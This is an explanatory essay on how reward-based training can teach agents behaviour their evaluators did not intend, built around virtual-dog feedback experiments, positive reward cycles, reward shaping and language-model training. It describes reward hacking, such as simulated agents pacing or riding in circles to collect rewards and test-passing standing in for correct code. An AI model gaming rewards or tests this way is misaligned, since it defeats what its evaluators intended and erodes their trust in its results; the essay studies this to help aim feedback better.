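# When reward training misses the norm: how agents learn low-level behaviour their evaluators did not intend, and how to aim feedback better

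## Norms, rewards and levels of behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a program or a robot, through numerical rewards. The agent acts, receives a number that rates what it did, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers in future. Engineers train game-playing programs, robots and large language models (the systems behind chatbots) this way, and animal trainers used much the same principle, with food and scolding, long before computers existed.

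The evaluator, the person or system whose judgements become the training signal, usually aims to teach something more general than the actions that earn the reward. A dog owner who praises a dog for walking up a paved path may want it to keep out of the flowerbeds, including beds that nobody has planted yet. But the praise follows particular steps, so the dog may learn those steps without learning the rule. Something similar happens with machines. *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), a theoretical article on teaching by reward and punishment, describes the results of letting people train reward-learning machines as "spectacularly disappointing" because the machines often unlearned their early training or picked up unintended behaviour that their trainers failed to notice.

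### How reward training works

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, asked volunteers to train virtual dogs in a yard of three by three tiles. The dog started at the bottom left, the house was at the top right, and the four tiles at the bottom right were flowerbeds. The other tiles formed a path up the left side and along the top. The volunteers had to teach the dog to stay out of the garden and take the path to the house, a route of four steps: up, up, right, right. After each step, they gave feedback on a sliding scale that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats. The researchers coded this feedback from −1 to +1.

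A few terms are enough to describe this yard, or any other problem of the same kind. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, gives the standard versions:

- A state, s, is the situation the agent faces. For the dog it is the tile it stands on.
- A primitive action, a, is the smallest choice the agent makes, here one step to a neighbouring tile.
- A policy, π(s) = a, is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state.
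- A reward, r = R(s, a, s′), is the number that follows when action a leads from state s to state s′.
- The return, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, is the sum of the rewards from now on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.
- The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the return to expect from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards.

A reward of this form is a Markov reward, which means it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

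Suppose the owner gives +1 when the dog enters the house, −1 for every step onto a bed and 0 for everything else, with γ at 0.9. The path earns 0 for three steps and then +1, so its return is 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the dog turns back once on the way, it needs six steps and the return falls to 0.9⁵, about 0.59. Cutting across the centre tile (up, right, up, right) also takes four steps, but the penalty lowers the return to about −0.17. On the starting tile, Q(start, up) is therefore 0.73. Q(start, right) is about −0.41, because after stepping onto the bed the dog does best to step straight back and take the path. An agent that picks the action with the highest value in each state will walk the path, and Ho and colleagues use this pattern of feedback as their example of teaching that works on a reward-maximising agent.

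Ho and colleagues (2017) use a jar of honey to distinguish reward from value. Eating the honey is rewarding in itself, whereas opening the jar is not, and has value only because it leads to the honey. The reward at one moment doesn't constrain the reward at the next (a person can enjoy ice cream and then feel sick from it), but values must be consistent with one another, because the value of each action depends on the value of what it leads to. Feedback on one step can therefore change what an agent does several steps earlier.

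The agent seldom knows the rewards in advance and has to estimate values by trial and error. A common method, Q-learning, corrects its estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state. The owner's purpose enters this calculation only through the number r.

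### What a norm is

A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis on agents that comply with norms, takes its notation from deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission. O p makes p obligatory, P p permits it and F p forbids it. A condition can follow a bar, so F(p | q) forbids p whenever q holds. For a dog, "Keep off the beds" is F(on a bed). If its owner lets it cross the beds when the path is blocked, that adds the exception P(on a bed | path blocked).

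To compare norms with rewards, we can treat a norm as a rule that divides whole courses of behaviour into permitted and forbidden. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), a mathematical study of what rewards can convey, uses a close formal counterpart, the "set of acceptable policies", which can be any non-empty selection from the policies open to the agent. The paper also considers orderings of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). An ordering can express finer preferences, such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point in under twenty.

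Many action sequences can comply with the same norm. "Go into the house and keep off the beds" sets no limit on the number of steps. Of the six four-step routes from the dog's starting tile to the house, only one avoids the beds. Three more walks comply in six steps, with one turn back along the path, and another eight comply in eight steps, which makes twelve permitted walks of eight steps or fewer. If the norm didn't require the dog to reach the house, a dog that lay down on the first tile and stayed there would also comply.

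One behaviour can also comply with several norms. The walk "up, up, right, right" complies with "keep off the beds", "walk only on paving", "take a shortest route to the house" and "keep the edge of the yard on your left". An owner who rewards that walk rewards compliance with all four norms, whichever one the owner had in mind.

A norm also needs a grounding, a mapping that specifies which concrete behaviours count as the actions it names. Alcaraz treats this as a separate kind of norm, the constitutive or "counts-as" norm, an idea from the philosopher John Searle. For example, leaving a shop with an item without paying for it counts as stealing, unless the person manages the shop. In the yard, standing on any of the four lower-right tiles counts as being in the flowerbeds. A program can store this mapping as a function that labels states, so that F(on a bed) applies wherever the label "bed"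 appears. If the owner digs a new bed and nobody adds the label, the norm itself stays the same, but the dog's stored version won't apply to the new bed.

### One walk at four levels

One action can have several true descriptions. In G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man moving his arm up and down is also pumping water, replenishing a house's water supply and poisoning the people who live there. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry "Intention" explains that repeatedly asking "Why?" reveals an order among such descriptions. The man moves his arm because he is pumping, and he pumps because he is replenishing the supply.

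Anscombe wrote about human intention, and a dog may have no such intentions. Several descriptions of its walk can still be true, and they differ in what other behaviour they would also cover.

| Description of the walk | Also fits | Does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Up, up, right, right | Nothing else | The same walk with one turn back |
| Walking the path to the house | A walk along the path with a turn back | Lying down on the first tile |
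| Keeping off the beds | Lying down on the first tile | Any step onto the four bed tiles |
| Respecting the owner's garden | Going round a bed planted last night | Knocking over a flowerpot that stands on the path |

The rows differ in level of abstraction, which is how general the judged thing is. This is separate from the grain of the feedback, which is how long a stretch of behaviour one judgement covers. For example, an owner can judge a single step as a case of respecting the garden. The treat is the same at every level. Ho and colleagues point out that the learner's difficulty is to identify which action, or class of actions, made the teacher give it. The simplest form of Q-learning does not attempt this. It stores a number for each pair of tile and step, which is the level of the table's first row.

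### From the norm to the behaviour

Between the norm in the evaluator's mind and the agent's later conduct lies a chain:

norm → feedback → reward signal → learned policy → behaviour in new situations

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper on the dog task, formalises the middle part of the chain. The teacher has a target policy, the policy the learner should end up with. This policy determines a feedback function, which assigns a positive or negative number to each observed step (state, action, next state), and the learner revises its own policy in response. Each link in the chain can fail separately.

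When giving feedback, the evaluator may react to something other than the norm. In the 2019 experiments, Ho and colleagues found a large group of trainers who rewarded the dog for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house. These trainers' feedback fits "stay on the path" well enough, but not the whole task they had agreed to teach.

Reward training converts an evaluator's judgement into a number. A scolding for going the wrong way becomes −0.5, and praise collected elsewhere can outweigh it. An agent may even find a positive reward cycle, a loop of actions that returns to its starting state with a net gain. To locate the problem, Abel and colleagues separate two questions that people tend to conflate, what the task is and which signal could express it to the learner. They note an apparent mismatch in abstraction between natural language and reward, and they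 prove that no Markov reward can express some tasks. An agent that earns high reward through conduct the evaluator never wanted is reward hacking. People do this too. Murphy retells the story of a government in India that paid a bounty for cobra heads and so created a market in breeding cobras.

An agent learning a policy from a reward signal can credit the wrong action for the reward. A pigeon that gets food while walking towards a button may have flapped its wings three seconds earlier, and it cannot tell from the food alone which action produced it. Ho and colleagues report that early learning theorists found animals in this position developed "superstitious" habits, repeating movements that had no effect on the food. An agent may also stop learning before it has found the best policy for its reward.

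The last arrow leads from the policy to situations that training never covered. There are 2,592 policies that fix one action for each of the eight tiles outside the house, and 72 of them take the dog from the start along the path to the door. All 72 produce the same four steps and would earn the same feedback on every training walk that follows the path. But they differ in what the dog does if someone sets it down in the flower bed. Some take it out by the shortest route, while others keep it walking up and down in the bed forever. Generalising to a different yard is harder still. Murphy distinguishes generalising across the states of one environment from generalising across environments, as a game-playing agent must when every round has a newly generated level, and an agent can do well at the former while overfitting to the one environment it was trained on.

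### How language models fit the chain

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token is a primitive action. The state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far. The policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible next token. In Murphy's basic set-up, the reward is zero for every token except the last, which receives a single score for the finished answer. The whole answer is the episode, the stretch over which the return is summed. When the model acts as an agent, running programs or searching the web, the episode is the whole run, and the results of its tool calls become part of the state.

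The score can come from several places. For mathematics and programming, a checker compares the answer with the known solution or runs a set of tests. Passing the tests then counts as writing a correct program, which is a grounding in the sense above and can go wrong in the same way. For tasks such as summaries or poems, developers usually ask people which of two answers they prefer and fit a reward model, a second network that predicts those preferences. If the reward model gives the answers scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). Another language model can replace the raters, sometimes with written principles in its prompt. The whole chain runs from a norm such as "do not mislead the reader" to raters' choices, a reward model's score, a trained model, and then prompts that no rater saw.

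The judgement is much further from the primitive action here than in the dog's yard, where each step got its own response. In GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often about eight. The algorithm compares each answer's score with the group's average and applies the result equally to every token in that answer. It therefore reinforces a misleading sentence in an answer that scores above average as much as the sentences around it.

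## How rewarding each correct step teaches an agent to go in circles

The owner in the dog's yard responds to every step, so the dog doesn't have to guess which step a treat was for. This feedback can still teach the wrong behaviour, because an agent that adds up its rewards may get more by repeating part of a task than by finishing it.

Suppose the owner gives the dog 1 for each of the four correct steps (up, up, right, right) and 0 for a step back along the path, with the discount factor γ at 0.9. Walking straight home returns

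1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ = 3.44

and ends the episode. Now suppose the dog walks as far as the door tile, the last path tile before the house, and then steps back and forth for ever. The first three steps earn 2.71, as before. From then on every second step earns 1, so the return is

2.71 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁸ + … = 2.71 + 0.9⁴ / (1 − 0.9²) = 6.16

The dog gets a treat only for moving towards the house, so each reward looks sensible. But the dog can step back and earn the same treat again, whereas entering the house ends the treats. Walking back and forth is therefore a positive reward cycle. Without discounting (γ = 1), its return would be infinite, and no final reward could match it.

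The owner can stop the dog from pacing in two ways. At the door tile, entering the house is worth 1 and pacing is worth 0.9 / 0.19, or 4.74. A penalty p for each backward step lowers the value of pacing to (0.9 − p) / 0.19, which is below 1 when p exceeds 0.71. The owner can also leave backward steps at 0 and raise the reward for entering the house above 4.74. The loop can still have a small net gain without trapping the dog. At a penalty of 0.8, each round gains the dog 0.1, but pacing forever is worth only 0.53, so the dog goes in.

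| Feedback | Straight home | To the door, then back and forth | The dog prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per correct step, 0 for stepping back | 3.44 | 6.16 | Pacing |
| The same, but −0.8 for stepping back | 3.44 | 3.09 | Home |
| 1 per correct step, 0 for stepping back, 5 for the house | 6.36 | 6.16 | Home |
| 1 for any step onto the path or into the house | 3.44 | 10.00 | Pacing |
| 1 for entering the house, 0 for all other steps | 0.73 | 0 | Home |

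These figures are for a dog that stays on the path. An owner may also give 1 for leaving a flowerbed, reasonably judging that getting out is correct. The dog can then loop from the door tile down onto the centre bed, left onto the path, and back to the door tile by going up and then right. Three of these four steps earn 1. The penalty for stepping onto the bed would have to exceed 2.10 before the dog preferred to go home, but the harshest punishment in the dog experiments counted as −1.

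### Two ways to learn from a treat

Whether such loops matter depends on what the learner does with feedback. Ho and colleagues compare two models. A reward-maximising learner treats the teacher's feedback f as a quantity to collect:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) = fₜ + max over π of E[γfₜ₊₁ + γ²fₜ₊₂ + …]

π_RM(s) = the action a with the highest Q(s, a)

This is the value Q from the previous section, with the teacher's feedback in place of the reward. It applies to any algorithm that ends up with the highest return.

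An action-signalling learner treats feedback as evidence about the target policy π*. It starts with a prior probability for every policy the teacher might have in mind and updates it by Bayes' rule after the history h of states, actions and feedback:

P(π* | h) ∝ P(π*) × ∏ᵢ P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π*)

π_AS(s) = the action a with the highest total P(π* | h), summed over all policies with π*(s) = a

The middle term is the likelihood that the teacher gives feedback f for an action if π* is the target policy. In their simulations and interactive experiments, Ho and colleagues set this to 1 / (1 + e^(−2f)) when the action matches the target policy and 1 / (1 + e^(2f)) when it does not. A treat (f = 1) then has a likelihood of 0.88 after a correct action and 0.12 after an incorrect one. On the starting tile, the dog can only go up or right. If it begins with no preference, one treat for going up raises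 its confidence in "up" to 0.88, and a second raises it to 0.98. If the teacher does nothing (f = 0), the likelihood is 0.5 either way, so the dog's confidence does not change.

This learner has no reason to pace, because another treat for stepping from the corner to the door tile only confirms what it already believes about the corner. Once it has tried the house and received a treat, it goes in every time. But if the owner rewards only the final step, this learner has no evidence about whether to go up or down from the second tile, whereas a reward-maximising learner can work that out from the value of the house.

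Positive reward cycles can therefore help test whether teachers expect the learner to maximise reward. Teachers who do should avoid creating these cycles, or remove them when the learner exploits them. Those who instead use feedback as a signal have no reason to notice them.

### What people reward

In Experiment 1a, 39 people gave feedback on 24 single steps, one for every possible move in the yard. A different dog took each step, so no dog had a history. To find out how much praise makes up for a scolding, the researchers also asked each person whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures of the two to nothing at all. They counted a loop through the flowerbeds as a positive reward cycle only if that person's answers made it a net gain for the dog. Even so, 36 of the 39 people produced at least one such cycle.

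The largest loop runs up, up and right along the path, then down through two beds and left to the start. A teacher who gave +1 for every correct step and −1 for every incorrect one would give a total of 2 for a full round. Participants' feedback for a round averaged 1.20 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.61). Ho and colleagues also computed the reward-maximising policy for each person's feedback, a check that an engineer can run on any feedback scheme before training. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, that policy went in circles for 38 of the 39 participants.

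The feedback fell into two large groups and a few small ones. Fifteen people marked correct actions, rewarding steps towards the house and punishing steps away from it. Sixteen rewarded any step onto permitted ground, which Ho and colleagues call state training. The remaining eight fitted neither pattern. An earlier analysis of the same responses by Ho and colleagues used a different distance measure and produced groups of 17, 17 and 5. The boundaries between groups are therefore not sharp, but both analyses found the two main patterns. Only one person's feedback resembled what a reward-maximising learner would need.

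State training, which seems the most direct way to teach "stay on the path", rewards the dog for each step that complies, and the dog can keep complying indefinitely. With a reward of 1 per step and a discount factor of 0.9, pacing up and down the path returns 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so only a final reward above 10 would bring the dog indoors. The owner can't fix this by punishing backward steps without abandoning the scheme, because a step back along the path breaks no rule about the garden. Punishing steps onto the beds and giving nothing for steps on the path would avoid this loop, but the owner would then need a separate reward for going into the house.

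State training can mislead an action-signalling learner too. If the dog steps back from the door tile before it has ever tried entering the house, the trainer praises it because the tile it lands on is allowed. The dog takes the praise to mean that the step was correct, so praise worth 0.5 raises its confidence that "back" is the right action at the door tile from 0.33 to 0.58.

Misunderstanding the task explains only part of the pattern. Before starting, participants described in their own words what the dog should learn, and only 5 of the 16 state trainers left out the house. Ho and colleagues suggest these people may have been teaching in stages, starting with the path, or may have assumed the dog could already tell path tiles from garden tiles.

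The original feedback scale mixed food and shocks with words, and people might use food as an incentive but words as a message. Experiment 1b therefore separated physical from verbal feedback. Forty people had a scale of shock, tap, rub and biscuit, and another forty had two strengths of scolding and two of praise. In the first group 36 people produced a positive cycle, and in the second 35 did, so the type of feedback made no detectable difference.

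### Whether teachers correct the loop

People can still reward loops when they train one dog over time, which is a more natural way to teach than judging isolated steps. In Ho and colleagues' Experiment 2a, 37 people trained a dog over eight "game days". They believed their training was working, but the researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. It wandered at random for two days, improved over the next three, walked the path perfectly on days six and seven, and walked the large loop through the beds on day eight. If participants had started generously and withdrawn their rewards as the dog improved, the loops would have stopped earning rewards by the end. Their rewards for correct steps did shrink a little each day, but the loop still earned 0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 gave it a positive total.

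Experiment 2b gave 41 people more time, with seven perfect days in a row before the dog walked the loop. The loop now averaged 0.19, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is the best evidence in these studies that people wean a learner off its rewards, so their feedback depends partly on the learner's current policy. But a correct step on the path still earned about 0.43. At that rate, if backward steps went unpunished, the dog would prefer pacing to any final reward below 2.04, and the maximum on the scale was 1. If reaching the house earned 1, a scolding worth just over 0.2 for each backward step would be enough to make the dog prefer going there. The dog never paced along the path on that day, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have scolded it for stepping backward.

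Unlike the dogs in those experiments, the dogs in Experiment 3 responded to feedback, so a teacher could watch a loop develop. Each of the three versions had 180 participants, each of whom trained one of six learners over ten days, with at most ten steps a day. Two of the learners were action-signalling and began with different priors. The other four were reward-maximising. They either learned by trial and error (model-free) or planned with a map of the yard (model-based), and began with either neutral or optimistic expectations. In Experiment 3a the dog took a random step a fifth of the time, and in 3b it always followed its learned policy. Experiment 3c replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without stepping on a white carpet.

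Before the experiment, Ho and colleagues had simulated a teacher who rewarded entering the goal along the path and punished garden steps and backward steps. All six learners learned the task from that teacher within the ten days, so they were teachable. The human teachers got all six to stay on the path, but they succeeded much more often at teaching the full task to action-signalling learners than to reward-maximising ones, which collected praise on the path and often didn't enter the goal. In Experiment 3a, learners that were better at finding the highest return were less likely to do what their teacher wanted. Planners did worse than trial-and-error learners, and optimistic learners, which explore more, did worse than neutral ones.

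The teachers showed little sign of adapting. In all three versions, they cut the rewards for path steps no more when the learner was exploiting them than when it was not. In 3a, the planners even received slightly more than the trial-and-error learners. In 3b, teachers training reward-maximising learners put a larger share of their reward on steps near the goal, where it helps to keep a loop going. However, the teachers had at most a hundred steps to notice the problem and knew only that the learner would learn from their feedback.

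Knox and Stone (2014) also found signs that trainers adapt. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, they asked people to train a simulated robot to reach a goal square in a small maze, using one key for reward and another for punishment. The feedback of 86.6% of trainers contained positive cycles, which Knox and Stone call positive circuits. But when the robot gave future rewards nearly full weight, most trainers punished more than they rewarded, and the trainers who got it to the goal were the least generous. One trainer reported that the robot responded only to the punishment key. Knox and Stone suspect that some trainers adjusted their feedback while others rewarded too freely and failed, but they could not separate the two effects with their data.

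### Shaping rewards without a profitable loop

Engineers have built the same loops with no human trainer involved. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a goal, with extra reward for progress, and it learned to ride in a circle and collect the extra reward repeatedly. A year later Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a way to add such encouragement safely, known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the task's own reward a shaping reward for each move from s to s′:

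F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a walk of n steps, these shaping rewards add up to

F₀ + γF₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Fₙ₋₁ = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The designer sets the potential of the house to zero, so a walk that ends there collects −Φ(s₀) in total. An endless walk collects the same amount, since γⁿ shrinks to nothing. Shaping therefore adds one constant to every course of behaviour from a given starting tile, and the task's own reward alone decides which course is best.

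For the yard, let the task's reward be 1 for entering the house, and let each path tile's potential be minus the number of steps left to the house. With γ at 0.9, the shaping rewards are:

| Between | Moving towards the house | Moving back |
|---|---|---|
| Starting tile (Φ = −4) and second tile (Φ = −3) | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Second tile and corner (Φ = −2) | 1.2 | −0.7 |
| Corner and door tile (Φ = −1) | 1.1 | −0.8 |
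| Door tile and house (Φ = 0) | 1.0 | None, as the episode is over |

The dog still gets encouragement for every correct step. Going straight home now returns 4.73, the original 0.73 plus 4. Walking to the door and pacing forever returns exactly 4, the original 0 plus 4. One round of pacing from the door tile gains the dog 0.19, but from that tile pacing forever is worth only 1, while entering the house is worth 2.

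A person could give this feedback in principle. Halving all the numbers would fit them onto the experiment's scale from −1 to +1 without changing the dog's preferences. But the teacher would need a consistent potential for every tile, including the flowerbeds. Without discounting, each scolding for a retreat would have to cancel exactly the praise for advancing over the same stretch of path. With discounting, the right amounts would also depend on the learner's γ, which a dog owner can't look up. The teacher would also have to scold the dog for retreating along the permitted path, a step that the 16 state trainers rewarded.

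Shaping doesn't give the learner any new information about the norm either. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner makes the same updates if the designer leaves out the shaping rewards and builds the potentials into its initial Q-values. The potentials are a hint about where to look first. If the task's own reward leaves out part of what the evaluator wanted, shaping will only help the agent find the wrong behaviour sooner.

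### Discounting, short horizons and the learner's own motives

The agent goes in circles only if it gives enough weight to later rewards. In the opening example, pacing beats entering the house only if γ / (1 − γ²) is greater than 1, which means γ must be above 0.618. But under state training, if a step onto the path and a step into the house both earn 1, pacing is better at any γ above zero.

Knox and Stone found the same dependence in people's feedback. They trained new agents on models of the rewards that 19 people had given while teaching an earlier program to drive a simulated car up a steep hill. With γ at 1, the agents performed as badly as the task allowed under all 19 models, although they collected more predicted reward than agents with γ at 0. In the maze, too, success fell as γ rose. With ten people or fewer in each group, agents with γ at 0.9 did significantly worse than those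 with γ at 0, but agents with γ at 0.7 did not. Earlier projects that trained agents from human reward had mostly discounted more steeply than is usual in reinforcement learning, and these results help explain why that worked.

Their earlier method, TAMER, sets γ = 0. It learns to predict the trainer's feedback and picks the action with the highest prediction, so it won't go in circles to collect more reward later. But the trainer has to micromanage. The agent can learn which step to take on each tile but not the purpose of the steps, so it can't work out another route if someone blocks the path. It also fails if the trainer expects it to work out the consequences of its actions. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) points out that TAMER learns a bad policy from ordinary rewards, because it assumes the trainer has already taken the future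 into account. A dog that learned this way, and was rewarded only for the last step, would wander along the path until it happened to reach the door.

With a fixed time limit, an agent still has an incentive to loop and delay finishing. A dog that does not discount future rewards and knows that the day ends after ten steps can walk to the door, pace for three rounds and enter on the last step, earning 7 instead of 4. A dog that plans only three steps ahead and replans after every step never enters, because each time it reaches the door tile, its best plan is to step back, step forward and only then enter.

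Learners also have motives of their own. If the effort of each step subtracts 0.42 or more from the dog's reward, the loop in the opening example no longer gives it a net gain. Under state training, the effort would have to subtract as much as the treat adds. A dog that loves the house might go in regardless of the feedback, while one that enjoys digging in flowerbeds needs stronger penalties. Ho and colleagues' formal definition allows for these differences. It counts a loop as a positive reward cycle only if the loop yields more than the target policy, given the learner's discounting, horizon and own rewards. Their experiments, however, assumed that the learner had no other rewards. They note that people successfully train dogs and children, who are good at maximising rewards, and infer that both probably read feedback as communication. Tiredness or a full stomach could also explain some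 of that success.

The loop can also disappear if the task never ends. Suppose the owner carries the dog back to the starting tile whenever it enters the house, and the dog treats this as part of one long walk. With a reward of 1 per correct step, going home repeatedly returns 10, compared with 6.16 for pacing. Even a state trainer's dog will then go in, provided the house gives slightly more reward than the path. According to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), two projects that successfully treated human feedback as reward both involved ongoing tasks like this, namely controlling a prosthetic arm and conversing in an online chat room.

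Knox and Stone tested the idea by making their maze continuous. Agents with a γ of 0.99 now learned well from human reward, and they learned where the goal was, which is more general than a sequence of steps. The change helped less for agents that mostly updated their estimates for squares near their current position, as many practical algorithms do. Trainers' generous rewards still caused problems for those agents.

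## What an evaluator's praise and criticism refer to

The dogs that paced for treats treated praise as a reward to collect, whereas most of their trainers seem to have meant it as a comment on the step. Even as a comment, "good" may mean that the outcome is worth having, that the trainer would have done the same, that the dog is making progress toward the goal, or that this step is better than what the dog usually does. The same step gets different scores under these meanings, and a learner has to use each kind of score differently.

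Suppose the owner values entering the house at 1, a step onto a bed at −1 and every other step at 0, with γ at 0.9. The four meanings then correspond to four quantities:

- The reward, R(s, a), is what the outcome of this one step is worth.
- The policy match is 1 if the target policy would pick this action and 0 if it would not.
- The value, Q(s, a), adds to the reward what the dog can still earn afterwards.
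- The advantage is A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). Here π is the dog's current policy, Q^π(s, a) is the return from taking a once and then following π, and V^π(s) is the return from following π straight away.

The table compares a trained dog, which always takes the path, with a dog that cuts across the centre bed nine times out of ten when it reaches the second tile.

| What "good" means | Second tile to corner, dog that usually cuts across | Second tile to corner, trained dog | Door tile back to corner, trained dog | Door tile into house, trained dog |
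|---|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome is worth having (reward) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| I would do that (policy match) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| You are on the way (value) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| That beats what you usually do (advantage) | 0.90 | 0 | −0.19 | 0 |

How a learner should use an evaluator's scores depends on what they refer to. If they are rewards, the learner should add them up over time, as Q-learning does. If they show whether an action matches the target policy, it should copy the actions that match. If they are values, it should compare the actions available on one tile and take the one with the highest score. If they are advantages, it should take an action more often when the score is positive and less often when it is negative.

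A dog that misinterprets its owner's praise can learn the wrong behaviour. An owner who praises by value gives 0.81 for stepping back from the door tile, because a dog at the corner can still get home. Entering the house gets 1, so the scores correctly rank stepping back as the worse choice. But a dog that adds up the scores can get 8.53 by pacing between the door tile and the corner, and only 1 by going in. If the owner praises by advantage instead, a dog that treats praise as a fixed score for the step will take the owner's later silence to mean that the step is no longer good.

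### Adapting to a teacher or adopting the teacher's values

In *Social is special*, Ho and colleagues argue that feedback works best when the learner treats it as information about value. They distinguish adapting to a teacher's rewards from adopting what the teacher values. Their example is a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys and scolds her for hoarding them. If she adapts, she learns that sharing brings praise, so she has no reason to share when he isn't there.

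She can adopt her father's values in two ways. She may conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as lasting friendships, even though she has not yet seen this happen. Ho and colleagues call this value feedback. Or she may come to find sharing rewarding in itself, which they call reward update. She may then also look for ways to share beyond those her father praised.

A learner that treats feedback as reward and one that reads it as information behave differently when the feedback stops. A Q-learner with a learning rate of 0.1 that has learned to expect a treat worth 1 will expect only about 0.35 after ten repetitions without one. Psychologists call this decline extinction. A learner that reads feedback as information has no reason to revise its view just because the teacher stops giving feedback, although Ho and colleagues expect the lesson to fade eventually if the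 learner never discovers what the action is good for.

Adopting also lets a learner draw conclusions about actions it has not tried. Suppose a mother scolds her toddler for climbing onto a chair beside a kitchen counter with a butcher's knife on it. The toddler sees the knife only as a shiny object. Climbing onto the chair, climbing onto the counter and playing with the object form a single plan, so a toddler who wonders why his mother scolded him can infer that the later steps are bad too. Learning by association doesn't support this inference, because the toddler could also associate the scolding with the refrigerator, which was there too. Feedback on one small action can therefore teach something close to a norm, but only if the learner infers the right plan. A toddler who hasn't noticed the knife may just learn to stay off that chair.

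Ho and colleagues' argument is theoretical, and much of their evidence for the necessary abilities comes from studies of imitation, though they also cite some studies of reward. In one, children who received stickers or praise for eating a vegetable they disliked still ate more of it three months after the rewards ended than children who had only been offered it. This is hard to explain if the children were only collecting rewards, though they may also have got used to the taste. In other studies, four- and five-year-olds followed their mothers' rules about toys when their mothers were away, and this was associated with milder and less frequent feedback. But the children's cooperation could have led to the milder feedback, because cooperative children need less scolding.

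The article also reviews research on other animals and finds little evidence that they teach one another through reward and punishment. Ho and colleagues suggest that most cannot work out what a teacher has in mind. This does not settle how much a dog can infer from a person's praise.

### Praise that fades as the learner improves

Ho and colleagues compare informative feedback to the game in which one player calls "warmer" or "cooler" to guide another to a hidden object. What counts as warmer depends on where the player already is, just as an action's advantage depends on the agent's current policy.

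On the second tile, suppose the dog continues up the path with probability p and otherwise cuts across the centre bed. Continuing up the path returns 0.81. Cutting across returns −0.19, because the dog loses 1 on the bed and gains 0.81 from entering the house two steps later. The dog's average return is therefore p − 0.19, so the advantage of going up is 1 − p and the advantage of cutting across is −p. When the dog takes the path one time in ten, going up earns praise of 0.9 and cutting across earns a scolding of 0.1. Once the dog always takes the path, going up earns no praise, although the owner's opinion of the path has not changed, and a lapse onto the bed earns a scolding of 1.

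Advantage can be positive even for a forbidden step. Suppose a dog on the second tile usually turns back and reaches the house through two beds, for a return of −1.05. If it cuts across one bed instead, the advantage is +0.86. An owner might well praise this improvement, then start punishing the same step once the dog can do better.

MacGlashan and colleagues, in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people give feedback like this. They asked online volunteers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones, and told each volunteer that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. Bad dogs walked straight through the green tiles, alright dogs took a long route around them, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. Each dog behaved as described for two episodes, and in the third every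 dog took the long route, so the volunteers were judging the same first step after different histories.

On a scale from −50 to 50, that step earned an average of +9.8 from people with a bad dog, −18.3 from people with an alright dog and −10.8 from people with a good dog. Only the bad dog's score differed significantly from the other two. So the learner's earlier behaviour can determine whether a step earns praise or punishment. But advantage doesn't predict the whole pattern. The alright dog was doing what it always did, so its advantage was about zero, but people still punished it. They may have compared its step with the shortest route, or lost patience with a dog that was not improving.

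When an evaluator scores similar behaviour differently, the difference could come from comparing the agent with what it had just been doing, though such variation is commonly treated as simply noise. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a method for learning from live human feedback, starts from that common view. In its experiments, 50 evaluators gave very different scores to nearly identical behaviour at different moments of the same episode, and the researchers took this as strong evidence of inconsistency. Slow reactions and wandering attention would also produce variation, and the scores alone can't separate these causes.

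### An algorithm for feedback that depends on the learner

MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), for feedback that follows the advantage. After each action, it changes the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α is the learning rate and f is the trainer's feedback. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that most increases the probability of the action. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent getting more feedback on likely actions because it takes them more often.

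Suppose the dog on the second tile takes the path with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), and α is 1. θ starts at 0, so the dog takes the path half the time. If it takes the path, the advantage is 0.5 and the update adds 0.25 to θ, which raises p to 0.56. If it cuts across, the advantage is −0.5 and the update again adds 0.25. Praise for the path and a scolding for the shortcut therefore change the policy in the same way, while silence leaves it unchanged. When the feedback equals the advantage on average, these updates lead to a policy that no small change can improve.

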